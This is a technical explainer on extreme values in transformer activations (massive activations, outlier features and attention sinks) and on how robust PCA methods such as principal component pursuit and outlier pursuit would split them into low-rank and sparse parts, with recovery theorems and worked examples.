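# Massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks as sparse structure in transformer activations

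## Activation matrices and three kinds of extreme value

A large language model represents text as tables of numbers and transforms them step by step to predict the next word. Most of these numbers are small, but in most models that researchers have examined, a handful are at least a thousand times larger than the typical one. Researchers call these massive activations, and they appear in the same few places for almost any text. They complicate the study of models with linear algebra because the standard tools weight numbers by their squares, so one entry a thousand times larger than its neighbours counts as much as a million of them.

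Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) is a family of methods for data with a few extreme entries. It splits a matrix M into a low-rank part L, built from a few shared patterns, and a sparse part S, which is almost all zeros. Whether this split makes sense for a language model's activations depends on what kind of matrix they form and which kind of extreme value it contains.

### From tokens to a T × d matrix

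Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table assigns each token a vector of d numbers, where d is typically a few thousand. These vectors are the rows of a T × d matrix. Every later layer preserves that shape, so the model has one activation matrix per layer, with one row per token and one column per channel. Each entry is an activation. Several papers on robust PCA use the transpose, with one data point per column, so a "column" in those papers corresponds to a token's row here.

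The matrix that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, credit the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output back. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

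$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)).$$

Since blocks only ever add, a large value that one block puts into the stream stays there until another block adds its negative.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the normalised matrix by three learned weight matrices to obtain queries Q, keys K and values V. It then computes

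$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M_{\text{causal}}\right),$$

a T × T matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The softmax makes every row sum to one, and the causal mask sets the shares for later tokens to zero. The head outputs AV, a weighted average of the value vectors. The block joins the outputs of all heads and projects them back to d channels.

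The feed-forward block works on each row separately. In the Llama family of models it takes a normalised row $\tilde h$ and returns

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth function close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. The formula multiplies two functions of the same input, so parts of the output can grow roughly with the square of the input.

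RMSNorm, the normalisation step, rescales a row h to $\sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, which has length √d, and a learned gain then rescales the channels. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm as a simpler LayerNorm that does not subtract the mean. Before the gain, the row (1000, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). The large entry shrinks to an ordinary size and the ordinary entries to nearly zero, an effect described in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Massive activations belong to the matrix before RMSNorm, so it matters a good deal whether an analyst decomposes the matrix before or after this step.

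### Massive activations, outlier features, attention sinks

An activation is usually called massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state, meaning the whole T × d matrix. This definition comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* calls the token and the channel in which a massive activation occurs a spike token and a spike channel.

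Sun, Chen and colleagues call their definition loose, and it does give some odd results. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied a version of it to 24 recent checkpoints from eight open model families, using the median of one token's d entries instead of the median of the matrix, and counted 20 that pass. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968, because that token's median entry is 13.9, which gives a ratio below 600. The other three failures are Qwen3.5 models with much lower peaks, between 122 and 956. The count of 20 is a little uncertain. Gemma-2-2B passes, although its listed peak of 2,992 and median of 50.5 give a ratio of only 59, and the listed values for Qwen3.5-27B give 742. Most of the passing models clear both thresholds by a wide margin, and Gemma-3-27B reaches 696,320. In 22 of the 24 checkpoints, the largest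 value anywhere in the network is in the residual stream.

An outlier feature is a whole channel. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found such channels in *LLM.int8()* while trying to multiply activations in 8-bit integers without damaging the model. They required a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. Six is small compared with 100, but the large values must recur across layers and tokens. In models of 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such values per sequence, all in six channels.

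A lone massive activation in a sequence of 4,096 tokens covers 0.02% of the positions, too few to make its channel an outlier feature. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked for overlap and found that none of the 10 outlier features in LLaMA-2-7B or the 25 in LLaMA-2-13B was a spike channel. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. One channel could still meet both definitions, and GPT-2-Medium comes close to having such channels. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports channels there with large values at every token position and the most extreme values at the first token.

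An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* to describe the first few tokens of a text. They attribute the effect to the softmax, which forces each row of A to sum to one. The model must therefore assign attention to some token even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and the first tokens are visible to all the others. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model attended to the line breaks just as heavily.

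Gu and colleagues describe the result as a "vertical" pattern in A and measure it by averaging the token's column. By their rule, a head has a sink at the first token if that average exceeds a chosen threshold of 0.3. A survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sink in Transformers*, gives a stricter rule, under which a token is a sink if its column sum exceeds τ times the mean column sum, with τ as high as 1,000. Because every row sums to one, the mean column sum is exactly 1 and no column sum can exceed T. A text of fewer than 1,000 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink when τ = 1,000, whereas under the 0.3 rule a column sum of about 20 is enough in a text of 64 tokens.

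Here are all three objects in a toy example with four tokens, four channels and invented numbers. The left half is an activation matrix and the right half is the attention matrix of one head.

| Token | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | **1,500** | −0.3 | **7** | **1.00** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **8** | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
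| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | **6** | **0.85** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | **9** | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The single entry of 1,500 is a massive activation, 5,000 times the median magnitude of 0.3. Channel 4 behaves like an outlier feature, a column of the activation matrix that is moderately large for every token. Token 1 is an attention sink, which is identified from its column in the attention matrix, where no entry can exceed 1. People tend to confuse massive activations with attention sinks because they often occur at the same tokens, but they appear in different matrices, and a low-rank fit to one matrix is not a fit to the other.

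### Singular values and what they measure

The singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses a T × d matrix M of rank r as a sum of r simple pieces:

$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0.$$

Each $v_k$ is a unit vector with one entry per channel, and each $u_k$ is a unit vector with one entry per token. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. Each $v_k$ is a direction in channel space, and the entries of $\sigma_k u_k$ give each token's component along it. The first direction, $v_1$, maximizes the total squared length of the rows' projections, so $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum of $\lVert Mv\rVert^2$ over unit vectors v. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries of M.

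Truncated SVD keeps the first k pieces and drops the rest. No other matrix of rank k comes closer to M in total squared error. This makes the method attractive, but relying on squared error also makes it vulnerable to a single entry of enormous magnitude.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same computation after centring, which subtracts from each column its mean over the tokens. Some analysts skip centring, and this choice affects some extreme values much more than others. A channel with the constant value c on all T tokens contributes $Tc^2$ to the sum of squares before centring and nothing afterwards. A single spike of size B in an otherwise empty channel contributes $B^2$ before centring and $B^2(1-1/T)$ afterwards. Centring therefore removes the constant part of an outlier feature but leaves a lone massive activation almost unchanged.

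Two numbers summarise how evenly the singular values are spread. One is the top-component share, $p_1$, where $p_j = \sigma_j^2/\sum_k \sigma_k^2$ is the share of component j. It lies between 1/r and 1, and many papers call it anisotropy. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) defines it on the centred matrix, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines it on the activation matrix without centring, so their values may not be comparable.

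The matrix entropy uses all the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one direction has the entire share and $\log k$ when $k$ directions have equal shares, so $e^H$ is a soft count of the directions in use. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) obtain the same quantity from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix $MM^\top$, which are the squared singular values, and connect it with other measures of effective rank.

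One reason to apply these tools to activations is that a model's working variables may occupy few dimensions. *Talking Heads* gives some support for this. In the two language models it studies, earlier layers pass information to later ones through low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

Another reason is to compare layers. Skean and colleagues tested the embeddings from every layer on 32 tasks and found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly all of them, by 2% to 16% on average. They also found that entropy dips halfway through models that predict the next token, and interpreted the dip as compression. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a corresponding bell-shaped curve in $p_1$, which peaks in the middle layers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses per-layer entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a faster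 model drafts tokens and the full model checks them. Interpreting or using the curves in these ways assumes that the spectrum describes the tokens in general.

### One entry in a 3 × 3 matrix

Consider three tokens and three channels, and two matrices that differ only in the top-left corner:

$$M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\2&1&-2\\2&-2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1000&2&2\\2&1&-2\\2&-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

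The rows of $M_0$ are perpendicular and all have length 3, so its three singular values are equal and no direction stands out. In $M$, the first right singular vector is about (1, 0.002, 0.002), so it points almost entirely along channel 1, and the matching left singular vector points along token 1. The last line of the table shows the effect of setting the corner entry to zero.

| Top-left entry | Singular values | $p_1$ | H | $e^H$ |
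|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.01, 3, 1.01 | 0.99999 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 3.37, 3, 2.37 | 0.437 | 1.060 | 2.89 |

M has one direction by its entropy, compared with three for $M_0$, even though eight of the nine entries are the same and tokens 2 and 3 are exactly as different from each other as before. A rank-one truncated SVD of M accounts for 99.999% of the sum of squared entries. It nearly reproduces the first row and column, but it replaces the block (1, −2; −2, 1), which holds the values of tokens 2 and 3 in channels 2 and 3, with four entries of about 0.004. After centring, $p_1$ still rounds to 0.99999. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a token whose row has a much larger norm than the others.

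Whether the rank-one answer is a mistake depends on whether one treats the large entry as part of the activations' low-rank structure or as an exception to it. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one and is also as sparse as a nonzero matrix can be, so the algebra alone does not assign it to L or to S. The evidence from real models is also mixed. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the same few channels on every input, at nearly constant values, which suggests structure. They also found that these entries often number fewer than ten among tens of millions, which suggests an exception.

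## What robust PCA recovers and what it assumes

A matrix with one nonzero entry is both low-rank and sparse, so it could belong to either part of M = L + S, and robust PCA needs a rule for choosing between splits. The obvious rule is to minimise the rank of L plus a constant times the number of nonzero entries in S. But Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues noted in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) that separating the two parts is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that works for every matrix.

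Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, replaced both counts with sums and named the result principal component pursuit (PCP):

$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=M.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert L\rVert_*$ adds up the singular values of L, whereas the rank counts the nonzero ones. Similarly, $\lVert S\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries of S. The weight λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the entries of S relative to the singular values of L. Both sums are convex functions, so every local minimum is a global one and standard methods can find it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied the same program independently.

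Switching from squares to absolute values reduces the influence of large entries, since moving an entry of 1,000 to S adds a penalty of only 1,000λ. PCP also has no absolute threshold for "large". If every entry of M doubles, both penalties double, and so do the optimal L and S. Whether an entry lands in S therefore depends on which split of the whole matrix has the smallest total penalty, not on whether the entry exceeds 100, or 1,000 times the median.

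To solve the program, Candès and colleagues alternate between the two parts. They subtract the current S from M, compute an SVD and reduce every singular value by a fixed amount, setting the small ones to zero, to get a new L. They then subtract L from M and shrink each remaining entry towards zero to get a new S. A correction matrix accumulates the difference between M and L + S and feeds it into the next round. The SVD in each round makes this slow. A surveillance video of 200 frames with 25,344 pixels each took 806 rounds and about 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (Gong, Lai and Ma, 2026) describes the main alternative for large matrices, which writes L as a product of two thin matrices and gives up convexity to avoid the repeated SVDs.

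### Two ways the split can fail

No algorithm can find the true L and S if another pair explains M just as well. This can happen when L is itself sparse. Candès and colleagues give the example of a matrix with a single nonzero entry, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues add an arbitrary sparse S to such an L. Moving the entry from L to S makes L zero and keeps S sparse, so the true pair can't be identified from M alone.

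The opposite trouble is an S that has low rank because its entries crowd into a few columns. Suppose L is a 3 × 3 matrix of ones and S subtracts 1 from every entry in the first column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\-1&0&0\\-1&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum M has rank one, so its simplest decomposition is L = M and S = 0, which is wrong. M contains no information about the first column of the original L.

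Recovery can fail even without exact cancellation. If S fills all of column j with arbitrary values, we can add any vector in the column space of L to column j of L and subtract it from column j of S. The columns of L stay in the same space, so its rank cannot rise, and S gains no new nonzero positions. Infinitely many pairs therefore sum to M with no increase in rank or support. The same argument works for a full row. Rank and support alone cannot determine the answer in such cases, so the one PCP returns depends on how it penalizes the two parts.

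Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Subspace Learning*, use video to explain the problem, with L as the background and S as the moving objects. An object that never moves or changes brightness adds the same values to every frame, so its part of S has rank one and looks just like background. In the airport video that Candès and colleagues decomposed, one person stood still throughout, and PCP put that person in L. If an object stays put for a fraction b of the frames and then moves, its part of S has rank about 1/b. Vaswani and colleagues conclude that b must be below 1/r, where r is the rank of L, unless one adds further assumptions. For activations, the frames are tokens and the pixels are channels, so the same problem can arise when a channel takes a steady extreme value on a sizeable share of the tokens.

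### Incoherence and the recovery theorem

To exclude a sparse L, Candès and colleagues restrict its singular vectors. Let L have rank r and singular value decomposition $L=U\Sigma V^*$, where the star denotes the transpose, U has one row per token and V has one row per channel. L is incoherent with parameter μ if

$$\max_i\lVert U^*e_i\rVert^2\le\frac{\mu r}{T},\qquad \max_j\lVert V^*e_j\rVert^2\le\frac{\mu r}{d},\qquad \lVert UV^*\rVert_\infty\le\sqrt{\frac{\mu r}{Td}}.$$

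Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so $\lVert U^*e_i\rVert^2$ is the squared length of token i's row in U. These squared lengths sum to r over the T tokens, so they average r/T. The first inequality uses the parameter μ, whose smallest possible value is 1, to limit how far any token can exceed that average. The second does the same for channels. The third caps the largest entry of $UV^*$. Vaswani and colleagues call it strong incoherence because the first two would allow entries up to $\sqrt{\mu r}$ times larger.

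A flat block gives a feel for the scale. Suppose L is zero except on k tokens and m channels, where all entries have the same magnitude and form a matrix of rank one. The nonzero entries of its singular vectors are then $\pm1/\sqrt k$ and $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and the smallest μ that meets all three conditions is

$$\mu=\frac{Td}{km}.$$

It equals 1 when the block fills the whole matrix and d when it fills one channel. For a single entry it is Td, which is almost 17 million in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

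Incoherence does nothing about an S of low rank. For that, Candès and colleagues assume that the nonzero positions of S are a uniformly random set, which makes a pile-up in a few columns very unlikely. Let s be the number of nonzero entries in S. Their Theorem 1.1 is that PCP with

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(T,d)}}$$

returns exactly the true L and S with probability at least $1-c\,\max(T,d)^{-10}$, provided that

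$$\operatorname{rank}(L)\le\frac{\rho_r\,\min(T,d)}{\mu\,(\log\max(T,d))^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s\le\rho_s\,Td.$$

Here c, $\rho_r$ and $\rho_s$ are positive constants that the theorem does not specify. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the rank can be at most about $59\rho_r/\mu$. The limit on S is looser, because S can cover a fixed fraction of all entries at any matrix size.

The theorem places no limit on the size of the entries in S and makes no assumption about their signs. The weight λ needs no tuning either, because it depends only on the shape of the matrix. Candès and colleagues derived a range of valid weights and chose a simple one. It isn't always the best choice in practice. For one of their videos, a larger λ, such as twice the standard value, gave slightly better pictures.

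### Incoherence restricts L, not S

The incoherence condition applies to the singular vectors of L, not to those of the activation matrix M. If the first singular vector of M points along a single channel, incoherence may still hold, because the spike may come from S, and the condition doesn't limit how spiky S can be.

If M is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of ones with a spike of 100,000 added to one entry, its first singular vectors point almost entirely at the token and channel of that entry, because the matrix of ones has a singular value of only 4,096. But L is still the matrix of ones, which has μ = 1, the best possible value. By the deterministic conditions described below, PCP recovers L exactly, however large the spike is. Incoherence would fail only if the spike belonged to L. Incoherence therefore can't determine which part a spike belongs to, because one has to assign the spike to a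 part before checking the condition.

The theorem assumes that the positions of the nonzero entries in S are chosen at random, and its probability is over this choice. This is a poor model of massive activations, which recur in the same few channels. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, but PCP may still succeed on them because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Candès and colleagues point out that their theorems don't guarantee success on video, where cars and pedestrians cover connected patches of pixels rather than random positions. PCP still separated the people from the background in their examples. In their simulations with 400 × 400 matrices, PCP seemed to succeed over a somewhat broader range of ranks and sparsity levels when the signs of S were tied to the signs of L than when they were random. Vaswani and colleagues note that guarantees in this field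 are often only sufficient conditions, and that their assumptions can be hard to verify on real data.

Two other results in the paper matter for matrices with only a few extreme entries. Candès and colleagues prove that if PCP recovers L and S as its unique solution, it also recovers the correct pair when some of the nonzero entries in S are set to zero, so removing exceptions never makes the problem harder. They also compared PCP with a program that is given the locations of the corrupted entries and fills them in from the rest. That program succeeded over a much wider range of ranks and error rates. An analyst can usually find massive activations by size alone, so this easier problem may often be the relevant one. But the analyst then has to decide beforehand that they are exceptions, which PCP was meant to determine.

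### Guarantees for fixed positions

Extreme activations don't occur at random positions, so guarantees that hold for a given set of positions are more useful here. Chandrasekaran and colleagues start from two sets of matrices. $\Omega_S$ contains every matrix that is zero wherever S is zero. $\mathcal T_L$ contains every sum of a matrix whose columns lie in the column space of L and a matrix whose rows lie in the row space of L. If the zero matrix is the only matrix in both sets, then M and the two sets determine L and S uniquely. A full column in S breaks this condition for every nonzero L, as the argument about column j showed.

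They then measure how close the two sets come to sharing a matrix. The quantity ξ(L) is the largest entry that a matrix in $\mathcal T_L$ can have if its largest singular value is at most 1. It is small when L is spread out. The quantity ν(S), which they write as μ(S), is the largest singular value that a matrix in $\Omega_S$ can have if its entries are at most 1 in magnitude, and it is small when the nonzero positions of S are spread out. PCP recovers both parts exactly, for a suitable λ, whenever

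$$\nu(S)\,\xi(L)<\tfrac16.$$

The two measures also obey an uncertainty principle. For any nonzero matrix N, the product ν(N)ξ(N) is at least 1, so no matrix can be both well spread as a low-rank part and well scattered as a sparse part. The product is exactly 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero entry.

Computing ξ and ν directly is awkward, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a simpler version. Let deg(S) be the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of S. Let inc(L) be the larger of $\max_i\lVert U^*e_i\rVert$ and $\max_j\lVert V^*e_j\rVert$, the unsquared lengths from the incoherence conditions. Then it is enough that

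$$\deg(S)\cdot\operatorname{inc}(L)<\tfrac1{12}.$$

This condition is easy to check but very strict. In an n × n matrix, inc(L) is at least $\sqrt{r/n}$. For n = 4,096 and r = 1 the minimum is 1/64, so S can have at most five nonzero entries in any row or column. At rank 29 or higher, the condition fails even if S has only one nonzero entry.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010) relax this considerably in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*. They also count the nonzero entries per row and column, but they measure the spread of L by the entries of $UU^*$ and $VV^*$. When L is spread out, these entries shrink like r/n, while inc(L) shrinks only like $\sqrt{r/n}$. If the spikiness of the singular vectors is bounded, S may have on the order of T/r nonzero entries in each column and d/r in each row, at any positions. The table compares the two results for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the most favourable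 case, where all singular vectors are perfectly flat. The last column uses a simplified form of Hsu and colleagues' condition for exact recovery.

| Rank of L | Nonzeros per row or column, Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Nonzeros per row or column, Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 273 |
| 10 | 1 | 27 |
| 100 | none | 2 |

Each guarantee also holds only for its own range of λ. The simple condition of Chandrasekaran and colleagues requires λ to exceed 2·inc(L), which is at least $2/\sqrt n$, so it never covers PCP with the standard weight $1/\sqrt n$. The range of Hsu and colleagues sometimes includes that weight. For a perfectly flat L of rank one and n = 4,096, their simplified conditions cover it as long as S has at most 21 nonzero entries in any row or column. The matrix of ones with a single spike meets this limit, since its S has only one nonzero entry.

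The older result has a further weakness for activation matrices, which are rarely square. Chandrasekaran and colleagues analyze n × n matrices and state that the analysis extends to rectangular ones if n is the larger dimension. Hsu and colleagues doubt this and think the argument works only if n is the smaller dimension. If they are right, a short text with T = 100 and 4,096 channels would get a much weaker guarantee, because n would be 100 rather than 4,096.

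Hsu and colleagues do not assume random positions, but they estimate that their conditions allow fewer nonzero entries than those of Candès and colleagues, by roughly a factor of the rank of L. *The Masked Matrix Separation Problem* (2025) describes the three results similarly. It presents the guarantee for random positions as the strongest and the conditions of Hsu and colleagues as an improvement on the first deterministic ones.

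None of these conditions depends on the size of the outliers, but some other methods do use it. Vaswani and colleagues describe an algorithm for data that arrive one vector at a time. It tolerates outliers in a fixed fraction of the time steps for each coordinate, whatever the rank of L, but it needs a good initial estimate of the low-dimensional space, a space that changes slowly or not at all, and a minimum size for most outliers. Massive activations should easily meet the size requirement, but it is much less clear whether successive tokens of a text stay near a slowly changing space.

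### Whole tokens as outliers

PCP treats each entry as a possible exception. One can also treat each token as a possible exception, so that the sparse part consists of a few complete rows. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, study this version. The formulas below are the transpose of theirs. Outlier pursuit solves

$$\min_{L,\,C}\ \lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert C_i\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+C=M,$$

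where $C_i$ is the row of token i in C and $\lVert C_i\rVert_2$ is its ordinary length. A row counts once by its length, however many of its channels are nonzero.

Let γ be the fraction of outlier tokens, and let r be the rank of L, whose rows are zero for those tokens. Xu and colleagues need only one incoherence condition, on the token side:

$$\max_i\lVert U^*e_i\rVert^2\le\frac{\mu r}{(1-\gamma)T}.$$

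It requires enough ordinary tokens along each direction of L that no direction depends on a single token. The channel side is free, so L may be concentrated in one channel. With $\lambda=3/(7\sqrt{\gamma T})$, outlier pursuit then succeeds whenever

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{9/121}{\mu r}.$$

An upper bound on the number of outliers is enough to set λ. With 4,096 tokens and μ = 1, the condition allows 283 outlier tokens for r = 1, 30 for r = 10 and 3 for r = 100. It allows a single outlier token as long as μr is at most 304.

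Outlier pursuit recovers less than PCP does when it succeeds. It recovers the row space of L, which is the set of channel directions that the ordinary tokens use, and identifies the outlier tokens that lie outside that space, but it doesn't recover L on the outlier rows. Xu and colleagues argue that no method could, since nothing remains of a point once all its coordinates are corrupted. If a token instead has one enormous entry and thousands of ordinary ones, PCP can move the enormous entry to S and keep the others in L, whereas outlier pursuit flags the whole token.

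Xu and colleagues also note that no algorithm can succeed in general once the fraction of outliers, γ, reaches 1/(r + 1). Suppose the tokens fall into r + 1 equal groups, each along its own direction, and the directions are linearly independent. Any r of the groups span an r-dimensional space, so each of the r + 1 groups is an equally good candidate for the outliers. The limit on γ in their own condition shrinks at the same rate as r grows, but with a constant more than ten times smaller.

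Outlier pursuit and PCP also differ in how they depend on the choice of channel coordinates. Suppose we rotate channel space by replacing M with MQ, where Q is a d × d orthogonal matrix. Multiplying L and C by Q changes neither the singular values of L nor the lengths of the rows of C. In outlier pursuit, every candidate pair (L, C) for M therefore has a counterpart (LQ, CQ) for MQ with the same objective value, so the best pair rotates with the data.

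Rotation also leaves the nuclear norm in PCP unchanged, but it can change the sum of absolute entries. For example, if a row has 1,000 in one of its 4,096 channels and zeros elsewhere, its absolute entries sum to 1,000. A suitable rotation spreads the row evenly over all the channels, with a magnitude of about 15.6 in each, which raises the sum to 64,000 while the row's Euclidean length stays at 1,000. The same vector in S can therefore add 64 times as much to the PCP objective in one set of coordinates as in another. This makes PCP the right tool only if the individual channels are meaningful, whereas outlier pursuit requires only that the individual tokens are.

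### Dense noise and stable PCP

Everything so far has assumed that M is exactly a low-rank matrix plus a sparse one. Real activations are at best approximately low-rank, with a long tail of small singular values. Plain PCP requires L + S to equal M, so that tail ends up as extra rank in L or as many small entries in S. *Sparse plus low-rank matrix embedding with applications in cancer radiotherapy optimization* (2026) notes the same limitation. Ordinary PCA handles small dense noise, while the basic form of robust PCA handles large sparse errors but doesn't explicitly account for small dense noise.

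Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a third part, so that M = L + S + Z. They assume only that Z is small overall, with $\lVert Z\rVert_F\le\delta$, where $\lVert Z\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Stable PCP then solves

$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_*+\lambda\lVert S\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert M-L-S\rVert_F\le\delta.$$

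For an n × n matrix that meets the conditions of the original theorem, they prove that with high probability the estimates $\hat L$ and $\hat S$ satisfy

$$\lVert\hat L-L\rVert_F^2+\lVert\hat S-S\rVert_F^2\le C\,n^2\delta^2$$

for some constant C. The error is proportional to the noise, and when δ = 0 the result reduces to exact recovery.

The guarantee is weak for large matrices. A more detailed version in the same paper bounds the total error by $(8\sqrt5\,n+\sqrt2)\,\delta$, which is about 73,000 δ for n = 4,096. If the entries of Z have a typical size of 1, the bound allows a typical error of about 73,000 per entry, enough to hide most massive activations. Zhou and colleagues report much better accuracy in simulations, so the weak bound reflects the proof more than the method. But the theorem alone doesn't justify trusting the small entries of L.

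Hsu and colleagues also allow perturbations, without assuming random positions. For the noisy version of outlier pursuit, Xu and colleagues lower the constant in their condition from 9/121 to 9/1,024, which reduces the maximum μr for one outlier among 4,096 tokens from 304 to 35.

For a language model, "noise" is a slightly misleading name for Z, because Z contains whatever the model computes that is neither low-rank nor sparse, and this may matter a great deal to the model's predictions. The analyst has to choose δ, which determines how much of the activation matrix to leave unexplained.

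### The block test

The recovery theorems start from a known L and S and give conditions under which PCP recovers them. With activations, we instead observe a pattern of extreme values and want to know how PCP would divide it between L and S. For a simple enough pattern, a short calculation gives the answer.

Let M be zero except for a block of k tokens and m channels. All entries in the block have magnitude a, and their signs are such that the block has rank one. The block has a single nonzero singular value. Since the squared singular values add up to the sum of squared entries, $kma^2$, that value is $a\sqrt{km}$. The two ways of storing the block therefore cost

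$$\text{in }L:\quad a\sqrt{km},\qquad\qquad\text{in }S:\quad \lambda\,a\,km=\frac{a\,km}{\sqrt{\max(T,d)}}.$$

S is cheaper exactly when $\sqrt{km}<\sqrt{\max(T,d)}$, which gives the test:

$$km<\max(T,d)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the block goes to }S,\qquad km>\max(T,d)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the block goes to }L.$$

At equality, both options cost the same.

Comparing two options doesn't prove that one of them is the best of all, since PCP could also divide the block between L and S. The optimality conditions that Chandrasekaran and colleagues give rule this out. A pair (L, S) is optimal if and only if there is a matrix Q that passes two checks:

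- Q equals λ times the sign of S wherever S is nonzero, and has magnitude at most λ everywhere else.
- Q equals $UV^*$ plus a remainder whose rows and columns are perpendicular to those of L and whose largest singular value is at most 1.

To certify that the whole block belongs in S, let Q be λ times the signs of the block. With L = 0 there is no $UV^*$ term, and the largest singular value of Q is $\lambda\sqrt{km}$, which is at most 1 when km ≤ max(T, d). To certify that the block belongs in L, let Q be $UV^*$. Its nonzero entries have magnitude $1/\sqrt{km}$, which is at most λ when km ≥ max(T, d). The solution is unique unless km = max(T, d), in which case any division of the block in fixed proportions between L and S is also optimal.

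The next table applies the test to entries of magnitude 1,000 in a matrix with 1,024 tokens and 4,096 channels, for which λ = 1/64.

| Block (tokens × channels) | km | Cost in L | Cost in S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 15.6 | S |
| 1,024 × 1 | 1,024 | 32,000 | 16,000 | S |
| 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 | 64,000 | 64,000 | tie |
| 1,024 × 4 | 4,096 | 64,000 | 64,000 | tie |
| 1,024 × 16 | 16,384 | 128,000 | 256,000 | L |

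The magnitude a cancels, so the results would be the same for entries of 0.01. PCP assigns a lone entry to S in any matrix larger than 1 × 1. It thus resolves the ambiguity of the single-entry matrix through the weight λ, without any evidence that the entry is an error. For any λ, the threshold is $1/\lambda^2$. Doubling λ, as Candès and colleagues tried on one of their videos, cuts the threshold to a quarter, and the 1,024 × 1 block in the table would then be a tie.

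A single row or column never goes to L outright under the standard weight, because km is then at most max(T, d). This holds for unequal entries as well. The split also depends on the shape of the matrix, so the same pattern can be assigned differently in two texts even if the model is doing the same thing in both. With d = 4,096, a constant pattern in two channels across all tokens goes to S if the text has fewer than 2,048 tokens and to L if it has more.

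The test also shows roughly how conservative the recovery theorem is. As a candidate for L, the block has μ = Td/(km), so the threshold km = max(T, d) means μ = min(T, d). In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, PCP assigns an isolated flat block to L whenever μ is below 4,096, but the theorem covers a rank-one L only for μ up to about $59\rho_r$.

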